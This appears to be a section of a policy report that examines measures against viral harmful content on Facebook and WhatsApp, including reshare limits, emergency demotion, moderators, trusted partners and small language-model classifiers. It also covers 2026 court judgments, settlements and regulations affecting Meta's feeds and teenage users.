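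The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, wants a permanent limit of two reshares. It says Facebook's researchers found this more effective than the billions of dollars spent on finding and removing harmful content. The published figures do not support a claim this broad because they cover inflammatory posts and misinformation but not other harmful content, such as child abuse or fraud.

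Users can also get around a cap by copying the text into a new post, which restarts the count. In the example, eight people would have made the third round of reshares. If one of them copies the rumour instead, it can get another 700 views. Copying takes more effort than resharing, so most people probably won't bother, but an organised campaign will.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, which rules out most content moderation. In July 2018, after rumours about child abductors led to lynchings in India, it began limiting forwarding to 20 chats at once, or five in India. In India, it also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos, as Fortune (2018) reported. WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to all users in January 2019 and later said this had reduced forwarding by 25%, according to The Jakarta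 Post (2020).

In April 2020 WhatsApp went further by limiting users to forwarding a "highly forwarded" message to one chat at a time (MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020)). A spokesperson told Techzim (2020) that the number of such messages had fallen by 70% within weeks. The limit followed a surge in forwarding early in the pandemic, so some of the fall may have occurred because the surge was fading. The figure also counts all highly forwarded messages, not just harmful ones.

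Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the earlier forwarding limits in networks of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Cutting the limit from 256 chats to five delayed a message by up to two orders of magnitude, but a very viral message still reached everyone, partly because people in the basic model never lose interest. In the real data, 80% of images circulated for no more than two days, so a long enough delay could stop many of them. When messages in the model had a limited life, those that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of users.

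Forwarding limits also slow many harmless messages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses data donated by about 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, covering nearly 6,000 groups. A fact-checker examined 2,019 items marked "forwarded many times" and found nearly two ordinary items slowed by the limit for each harmful one. There were 1,149 ordinary items, such as greetings, advertisements, religious messages and local news, compared with 401 pieces of misinformation, 116 of propaganda and 111 of hate speech.

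Harmful messages travelled through longer and wider chains, so a limit on forwarding should reduce their reach more than that of other messages. However, the people who donated the data chose which groups to share and may have held back the worst ones. A limit would also delay warnings and calls to protest, which matters more than delaying a "good morning" message.

### Prompts and rate limits

Prompts leave the choice to the user. Social Media Today reported that people opened articles 40% more often when Twitter asked whether they wanted to read them before retweeting. More reading does not necessarily mean that people share less false information. In October 2020 Twitter also steered American users towards adding a comment when they retweeted. It restored ordinary retweets in December, noting that 45% of the added comments were single-word affirmations. Prompts are easy to translate, but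 they are unlikely to deter someone who already wants to spread a rumour.

A rate limit caps how many posts, messages or invitations an account can send in a given time. Tighter limits for new accounts make banned accounts harder to replace. The closest documented example is a cap on group invitations, which *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate* (Beecham and Carter, 2021) lists among Facebook's emergency measures.

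Facebook had reason to want such a cap. The "Stop the Steal" group, which falsely claimed that Democrats were stealing the 2020 US election, gained more than 360,000 members before Facebook removed it, according to TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the 'Facebook Papers'*. No published data show how much the cap achieved. It would also slow a legitimate protest movement that forms within a week, and tight limits on new accounts would restrict people who have only just come online.

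### Breaking the glass

Facebook staff called their emergency measures "break glass" measures, after the glass on a fire alarm. The Wire found in internal documents that the company used some of them late in India's 2019 general election, partly because user reports had risen. In September 2020, Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, said the company had already significantly restricted the circulation of content in countries with "real civic instability", as Robertson reported for The Verge.

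For the American election that November, Facebook prepared 63 measures. Some did not depend on the content of posts. For example, Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old and slowed fast-spreading links from unfamiliar websites. Other measures relied on classifiers. One demoted each post in proportion to the estimated chance that it broke the rules on hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 60% chance lost 60% of its score. Another froze comments in groups where hateful comments were common. Measures that rely on classifiers are available only in languages that have a working classifier.

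Facebook switched most of these measures on in October and early November, and began withdrawing them at the end of November. By early December its metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. A senator asked Facebook to keep the measures for Georgia's run-off election on 5 January, but managers considered them to be for national events, not state elections. Staff also switched off three measures, including the comment freeze, too early by mistake and decided not to restore them. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Facebook brought many of the measures back, then withdrew most of them again over the next three months. It kept a few permanently, including demoting probable hate speech and no longer recommending political groups.

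*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion posts that Americans reshared around the election. False posts with at least 100 reshares were reshared an average of 770 times before the emergency period, 495 times during it and 572 times after the first withdrawal. This pattern is consistent with the measures having worked.

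The number of such posts fell by about 90% between July and December, but the decline began months before the emergency period. Widely reshared political posts of all kinds also fell by about 70%, which would be a serious drawback if the measures caused it. The academic researchers could not separate the causes because Meta did not give them the details they requested.

Critics object most to the timing of these measures. Frances Haugen told British legislators that Facebook slowed harmful content only once a crisis had begun. Amnesty International (2023) wants the measures in place as soon as a high-risk situation arises.

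In November 2021, a year into Ethiopia's war, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021) that it was reducing the spread of posts "shared by a chain of two or more people". Amnesty called this too slow. But Meta said it was "continuing" the measure, and according to an undated internal note, staff had already launched a version in Ethiopia, so it may have begun much earlier. Outsiders cannot judge the timing unless Meta publishes when it switches each measure on and off.

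Slightly demoting long reshare chains is the best candidate for a permanent measure. It has little effect on ordinary posts, and it doesn't depend on a manager in California recognising a crisis in time. Freezing comments is harder to justify outside an emergency, because it stops everyone in a group from commenting because of what some members wrote.

### Reviewers, datasets and small models

A reshare cap would probably not have saved Meareg Amare, the Ethiopian professor, because the posts about him could endanger him by reaching only a few violent people in one city. Protecting him required a moderator who could understand the posts and act on them.

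Hiring reviewers by dialect reduces the misunderstandings that come from assigning one person a whole region, but platforms also need enough reviewers. In 2021 Facebook told McNeil and Milko that it had more than 100 Burmese speakers on its Myanmar team. The country had an estimated 28.7 million Facebook users, so there may have been nearly 290,000 users for each speaker, slightly more than for each moderator in Ethiopia.

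Pay and working conditions affect how long experienced moderators stay. Moderators in Kenya sued Meta over low pay, poor conditions and constant exposure to disturbing material, and in June 2023 a court ordered the company to offer them mental health care, according to New America. An earlier suit alleged that a contractor had recruited people with advertisements that did not mention moderation. No published study shows how much raising pay would improve accuracy, but trying it would be cheap. Doubling the pay of Ethiopia's roughly 25 moderators would cost about $150,000 a year if they earned $500 a month, a typical wage for the work in North Africa.

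Better pay will achieve less if managers ignore what moderators tell them. A moderator for Ethiopia told Amnesty that giving feedback felt like a formality.

Speakers can also build the datasets that classifiers need. If three people spend a minute each labelling every post in a set of 20,000, the work takes 1,000 hours and costs $15,000 at $15 an hour. If only 1% of the posts are hateful, the dataset has 200 examples of hate speech, and collecting 2,000 from random posts would cost $150,000. Searching for known slurs would find examples more cheaply, but a model trained on them could miss hatred expressed without slurs, as it often is in Quechua. Native speakers can help by suggesting phrases and situations to look for.

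A small model can learn a good deal from limited text. In 2021, researchers trained AfriBERTa on less than a gigabyte of text in 11 African languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. In several of these languages it matched or beat larger multilingual models at recognising names and sorting news by topic, though veiled threats are harder to recognise than names or topics. A university or local group can afford to retrain a model of this size when new slurs appear. A company that prefers a much larger model still needs the local speakers' dataset to test it.

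Platforms also have to use the models they have. In May 2020, a Facebook employee wrote that a hate-speech classifier was available for Myanmar but was not being used or maintained. Platforms may need to adjust their tools for each country. Demoting repeat offenders worked well in Ethiopia but poorly in Myanmar, and Facebook's engineers did not know why.

### Trusted partners

Meta lets selected organisations, which it calls trusted partners, report posts through a special channel. These partners can explain why a phrase is dangerous in a particular place. In February 2023, Meta had 465 of them in 122 countries.

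Meta's local partners in Ethiopia reported the posts about Professor Meareg Amare in October 2021 and raised them in two video meetings. The warning came in time for Meta to act before his death, but the company agreed only to monitor the posts, according to Amnesty, which cites reporting by Business Insider. A partner recalled staff saying, "We are not arbiters of the truth." On 9 November, six days after the professor's death, Meta announced that it had temporarily expanded its rules in Ethiopia to cover claims that individuals were spies or traitors, a change that might have covered the posts.

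*Safety at Stake* (2023), by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, gathered the experiences of 24 Meta partners, including Internews. Almost all those interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one response, and Internews once waited 232 days. After Russia's full-scale invasion, partners in Ukraine usually got an answer within 72 hours, while those in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports. Partners with a personal contact at Meta often messaged them on WhatsApp or Signal instead of using the reporting channel.

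Internews drew the sample from its own contacts after Meta declined to tell its other partners about the review. Meta called the sample small and unrepresentative. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) reports that the median time to a final response was 0.87 days in the second quarter of 2024, and that Meta resolved 81% of cases within five days, up from 69% two years earlier.

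But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Reports also quadrupled over those two years, from about 11,800 posts and accounts a quarter to 49,200. If the percentages apply to these totals, the number that took more than five days rose from roughly 3,700 to 9,300. Meta gives figures for Africa as a whole but not for Ethiopia.

Partners do this work unpaid, and for some it is risky. In many countries the abuse comes from the state or its allies, and partners fear that Meta's policy staff, who deal with governments, can see who reported it. The fast service in Ukraine suggests that Meta can fix the delays by assigning more staff. Protecting partners' identities would also require keeping their reports from anyone responsible for government relations.

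### Assessment before entering a market

UN investigators recommended in 2018 that platforms assess their effect on human rights and act on the risks before entering any new market, especially one with ethnic or religious tensions (The Verge, 2018). Facebook had expanded with much less preparation. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* reports that a former employee on Facebook's project to connect the next billion users could not remember anyone directly asking the company's top executives about safeguards.

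In Myanmar, even a brief assessment would have found that Facebook had almost no Burmese-speaking reviewers and that most phones used a font its software could not read. But Facebook already operates almost everywhere, so the main opportunities for assessment are now before a new feature or an election. A company can also easily ignore an assessment, so it would be more effective if the company agreed in advance not to launch until it had, for example, reviewers for each major language.

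### Cost, speed and the risk of abuse

| Remedy | Cost to the company | Time to take effect | Main error | How a government could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshare and forwarding limits | Low, apart from lost engagement | Hours | Slows true and false posts alike | Demand limits during protests |
| Emergency demotion by classifiers | Low where classifiers exist | Hours | Hides harmless posts | Press for demotion of its critics |
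| Trusted partners | Low, because partners work unpaid | Hours to months | Misses people whom no partner represents | Identify and threaten partners |
| Reviewers hired by dialect | Wages every year | Months | Personal bias and fatigue | Put pressure on local staff |
| Datasets and models built by speakers | Modest, with constant upkeep | Months | Misses new slurs | Use the model to find dissent |
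| Assessment before entry | Low | Before launch | Misses later changes | Withhold access or information |

A government would find it hard to aim a reshare limit at one opinion, but a government that controls television and radio could still gain from slowing resharing for everyone. Meta says it reports publicly on how it responds to governments' requests to take down posts. A request to slow resharing might not appear in those reports unless Meta chose to include it, because no posts would be taken down.

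Limits on spread are most useful where reviewers are slow. Suppose each step of the rumour in the earlier example takes six hours, and a reviewer removes every copy a day after the first post, at the end of the fourth step. By then the rumour has had 3,100 of the 6,300 views it would have reached without removal, or 900 views if the platform halves the audience of long chains. If the response takes a month, as it often has in Ethiopia, removal prevents no views, but halving audiences still keeps the total at 1,100.

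## What courts and regulators have required

Meta could adopt most of the measures described so far without anyone's permission, but its executives often weakened or rejected those that reduced engagement. Courts and regulators can overrule those executives. They can change what the ranking aims for, limit its effects (for example, by capping the hours a teenager spends on an app), or make the company pay for harm. In 2026, American courts and state attorneys general imposed limits and payments on Meta but barely changed its ranking. A California law and the EU's Digital Services Act address ranking more directly.

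### The New Mexico judgment

On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The state's courts had earlier applied the idea to a smoky junkyard and a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater.

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may make the owner stop the emissions but may not close the factory or obstruct what it produces. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta. In his reading, the factory is the platforms, its product is posts and advertisements, and the pollution is psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. He treated the harm as public because it spread to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

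This reasoning counters the companies' argument that an unsafe product loses its users, because a school that spends time dealing with fights that began on Instagram cannot protect itself by closing an account.

Meta also pointed to other platforms and other causes of distress among young people. Biedscheid cited a California case against makers of lead paint and held that a company that contributes substantially to a nuisance must help to end it even if others also contribute. But he took the other platforms into account when he set the amount Meta must pay.

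Meta must pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the harm. Of this, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening, and the rest covers prevention, referrals and administration. New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. Judge Biedscheid cut the state's plan from 15 years to five and rejected funding for new clinics. In March, a jury had already set $375 million in penalties for 75,000 violations of consumer protection law. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Meta takes in the combined $942 million about every 32 hours.

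The judge also ordered changes to the apps for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- They may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- Meta may not send them push notifications between 10 pm and 7 am or during school hours, apart from messages from their contacts and urgent alerts.
- Meta must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- Meta may not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to, and those adults may not message them.

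The monthly cap averages three hours a day, so it would affect only heavy users. Evidence in the case showed that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The cap would reduce that by more than a third. A teenager who scrolls for two hours and 50 minutes every day would stay under the cap. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could also still spend ten hours on the app on a Saturday.

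New Mexico had also asked for changes to the algorithms. In paragraph 173 of the judgment, Biedscheid refused to order anything concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests "vague and aspirational", and wrote that granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership and would probably violate federal law and the constitutional protection of speech. He declined to order changes to autoplay and endless scroll for similar reasons, adding that Meta's rivals use the same features and were not parties to the case.

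A state could fix the vagueness by asking for something measurable, such as removing predicted comments from the ranking formula for minors or testing each change for a year, but it would still have to overcome the legal objections. The ban on recommending children to unconnected adults shows how far this judge was willing to go. Meta can keep optimising its other recommendations for new connections, but it must exclude these, which the court found most dangerous.

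*Meta ordered to pay $567 Mn to US for 'public nuisance'* (Aktan, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal. The orders last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta also has no deadline for introducing the measures, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The appeal described in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (ABC News, 2026) concerns a different case, in Los Angeles.

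### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the victim generally cannot sue Meta for carrying it. The New Mexico Department of Justice therefore sued Meta over how it designed its products rather than what people posted.

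Biedscheid accepted this distinction. He found no binding precedent but relied on several rulings from elsewhere. In one, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the claim concerned a feature that Snap had built. Another involved a ten-year-old girl who died imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The appeals court in that case held that the recommendation was TikTok's own "expressive activity", which Section 230 does not protect.

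That second argument creates a difficulty for regulators, because if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, may protect it. Platforms have a difficulty too, because they would like to call their feeds other people's speech when someone sues them for damages, but their own speech when a legislature tries to regulate them.

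In New Mexico, Meta must pay for harm that its ranking contributed to, but it does not have to change the ranking. News From The States reported that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do.

A payment could change the ranking indirectly if it rose and fell with the harm. Economists recommend taxing pollution on this principle, so that a factory saves money on each ton it avoids emitting. The New Mexico fund is a fixed sum, so another hour of scrolling by a teenager earns Meta as much as it did before. Meta's only financial reason to make the feed less compelling is the risk of another lawsuit.

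A second New Mexico case led to a much larger penalty for Meta's public statements. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had wilfully misled people about its data collection, misinformation and hate speech, and its special treatment of government figures (News From The States, *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state*, 2026). The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion (Hendricks, *'No corporation is too powerful'*, 2026). The debt grows by 15% a year, or about $10 million a day, until Meta pays it (Rio Grande Sun, *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B*, 2026).

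This is by far the larger judgment and, unlike the nuisance case, it concerns hate speech. But the offence was misleading people, so Meta could avoid repeating it either by moderating better or by promising less.

### The settlement with 47 states

A separate trial against Meta opened in a federal court in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, the company agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The main agreement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it.

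Several terms become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar ones:

| Term | From the start | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Night block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's payments over ten years | About $12.7 billion | About $5.3 billion more |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block, and neither applies to direct messages. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the stricter limit as one hour, but the agreement sets it for each app, so a teenager could spend one hour on Facebook and another on Instagram without exceeding it.

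Meta must also stop showing under-18s the number of likes or reactions on posts, and must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check compliance, whereas Biedscheid had refused New Mexico's request for a monitor. The settlement's limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is stricter than the monthly cap in his order, but parents can lift it, which his order did not allow.

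One settlement term affects the ranking objective. It requires Meta to offer teenagers a non-personalised, chronological feed, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general*. Teenagers have to choose this feed, though, and few people change such settings.

The District of Columbia announced a guaranteed sum of $12.1 billion and Connecticut announced $12.19 billion, while Meta's figure was $12.7 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's total of about $18 billion appears to include Texas, which would explain most of the difference.

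If Meta pays $12.7 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, the payments are worth about $9.8 billion today at 5% interest, close to the $9.89 billion charge in its third-quarter accounts. Each instalment would be about 0.5% of its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rossini's (2026) headline, *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, is therefore roughly right about the size of the burden, but a tax would grow with Meta's revenue and these instalments would not.

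### Competition for attention

Meta argued that its new limits would work only if other companies adopted them. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another", it wrote in a statement carried by MLex's *Meta calls on YouTube, TikTok to protect teens following settlement* (2026). Meta had an interest in saying so, but users do move between platforms. In the experiment that hid toxic posts from people's feeds, participants spent less time on the filtered sites and more on others.

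Suppose a teenager spends 100 minutes a day on each of two apps, and advertisers divide a fixed $200 between the apps according to time spent. Either app could cap use at 60 minutes. If only one does, the teenager spends half of the lost time on the other.

| Who sets a cap | Minutes on app A | Minutes on app B | Revenue of A | Revenue of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | $100 | $100 |
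| Only A | 60 | 120 | $67 | $133 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | $100 | $100 |

App A loses a third of its revenue if it acts alone and none if both apps act, although the teenager's total time falls most when both act. Real advertisers could move their money to a third app or to television, so both companies would probably lose some revenue. The example still shows why a company might refuse to adopt a limit on its own but accept it as an industry rule.

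Meta's teen social media settlement starts with modest limits and tightens them once rivals are bound too. Roughly $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement*. Meta names only YouTube and TikTok in its own account. Connecticut's attorney general told the other companies, "You're next," and the extra money gives the states a reason to pursue them.

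Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, point out that the deal could benefit Meta by drawing competitors into the same regime while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. Meta would pay more if its rivals joined, but it would also stop losing teenagers to apps without limits. This is a fair criticism of the settlement as a punishment but a weaker one of it as a safety measure, since teenagers gain from limits on every app whatever Meta's motives were.

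A more serious weakness is that the companies would coordinate on time limits but not on ranking. Two apps with one-hour limits would still compete to fill that hour, and each minute would become more valuable to them, so they could respond by making the hour more intense.

### California's law on addictive feeds

A law can bind every competing platform at once. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day, and by 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor. SB 976 changes the ranking objective most directly of the American measures described here, because minors get a feed without behavioural predictions by default.

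Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, one day before the New Mexico judgment. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated platforms' content moderation decisions as protected expression. Davila accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value, but he described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". On his reasoning, an algorithm that shows cat videos because it predicts the user will watch them expresses no opinion about cats.

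The comparison leaves out the company's choices. X's staff decided that a predicted reply should count for ten times as much as a predicted like, and Facebook's staff once counted a long comment as 30 likes. These judgements changed what people saw. Davila's ruling depends on the narrower point that a company can choose such numbers to keep people scrolling without trying to convey a message. That seems right for a feed ranked only by engagement.

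It is less clear whether other feeds are protected. By Davila's reasoning, a feed that demotes insults or promotes agreement between opponents would have a stronger claim to protection than one that only predicts clicks, so a company might add such goals partly to avoid the law.

His ruling was also preliminary. He decided that the companies were unlikely to win, and a higher court could disagree. Biedscheid reached nearly the opposite view of the First Amendment, though he was considering an order to redesign a feed, not a rule about personalisation. Judges have also disagreed about like counts. Biedscheid thought they had little to do with content and ordered Meta to hide them from minors, but in 2025 a federal appeals court had blocked a similar requirement in SB 976 as a restriction on speech.

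### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators more ways to influence ranking. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to public security, fundamental rights, minors and people's wellbeing. They must consider how their recommendation and moderation systems affect these risks, then take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. Meta's maximum fine would be about $15.5 billion at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

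The Act lets companies choose their own remedies first. This suits a regulator that knows less about the systems than the engineers do, but it also means that the people who profit from a feed are the first to describe its dangers.

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It cited endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable endless scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Changing the recommender system would go further than anything Biedscheid was willing to order. TikTok rejected the findings and can defend itself before the Commission makes a final decision.

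An earlier case ended quickly. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people with points for watching videos.

The largest platforms must also offer every user, adults included, a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed, because its apps had been switching them back to the profiled one.

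### Age checks and disputed harm

Rules for minors work only if platforms know which users are minors. About 1.03 million adults in New Mexico used Instagram each month in early 2024. If Meta's software misclassified 2% of them as minors, about 20,600 would have to prove their age to avoid the restrictions. Most could show a driving licence or passport, but people without documents would find it harder, and everyone who complied would give the company more personal data. Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Huamani and Schuettler that companies can verify ages while protecting privacy, but that doing so "is not easy".

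A federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so Meta cannot freely gather the information it would need to recognise them. Biedscheid concluded that he could not order Meta to make children submit personal data to prove their age. He instead adopted measures Meta had proposed, including asking for proof of age when its software predicts that a user is under 13 and deleting the account if the user provides none within 30 days. He called the measures "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta had earlier told the court that an order to verify ages would force it to leave the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026).

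Requiring parental consent has drawbacks of its own. A gay teenager with hostile parents may depend on recommendations to find a supportive community, and under SB 976 would need those parents' permission to keep receiving them. Minors also have rights to speak and to read. A night block stops teenagers from posting as well as from reading the feed, although the settlement still allows private messages.

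It is unclear how much these rules will help. In New Mexico, the health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that 21% of children with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He used a 2023 survey of the state's students, adjusted for other factors it recorded, and reviewed published research. It is hard to tell from such a survey whether social media made teenagers unhappy or whether unhappy teenagers use it more.

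Biedscheid accepted Ward's analysis despite criticism from Meta's expert. A judge may do that because the legal question was whether Meta had contributed substantially to the harm. But Ward's figure covers all social media, so it does not isolate Meta or its ranking. It also cannot show what a 90-hour cap would achieve.

Because the limits end on a user's eighteenth birthday, researchers should be able to get better evidence by comparing the sleep and mood of people just under 18 with those of people just over 18. The New Mexico order would help them, since it requires Meta to keep its research data available and lets university boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

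### Adults, neglected languages and conflicts

| Measure | Change to the ranking objective | Limits on its effects | Price | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico nuisance judgment | None | Time, notifications, like counts, contact with adults | $567 million | Mainly under-18s in New Mexico |
| New Mexico judgment on misleading statements | None | None | $25 billion | Facebook users in New Mexico |
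| Multistate settlement | Optional non-personalised feed | Time, night use, notifications, like counts | Up to $17.1 billion | Under-18s in the states and territories that settled |
| SB 976 | Personalisation off by default | One hour a day by default | Penalties for violations | Minors in California |
| Digital Services Act | Non-profiled option, with further changes possible | Measures against the risks each company finds | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Everyone in the EU |

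These measures do very little for American adults. Biedscheid ordered Meta to show adults in New Mexico a monthly banner linking to safety information, but their feeds stay the same. There is no new protection for adults who lose sleep to endless scroll or who belong to a minority attacked in a viral post.

The Digital Services Act covers adults and requires companies to consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks. The Commission could ask whether a platform protects Arabic or Tamil speakers in Europe. But the Act concerns risks within the EU, so a platform could satisfy it without testing its Arabic classifier on North African dialects, or without having a classifier for Tigrinya.

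Companies can extend a protection worldwide once they have built it, and a time limit or a chronological feed works in any language. But Meta may choose not to extend its protections, just as it chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Teenagers covered by the American settlement can expect an answer to most reports within six hours, while Meta's partner organisations in Ethiopia have waited months for a response.

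People in countries at war also need a regulator they can trust. Ethiopia's prime minister posted some of the most inflammatory language of the Tigray war, and Myanmar's army ran propaganda pages. Giving either government the power to order changes to a feed could have made the feed more dangerous. An independent court in another country may be a safer place to bring a claim, which is partly why the case over the killing of Meareg Amare matters. His son and the other petitioners are asking a Kenyan court to order changes to how Facebook recommends hateful posts, and to require enough moderators who understand the languages of the people at risk. None of these American measures requires either.
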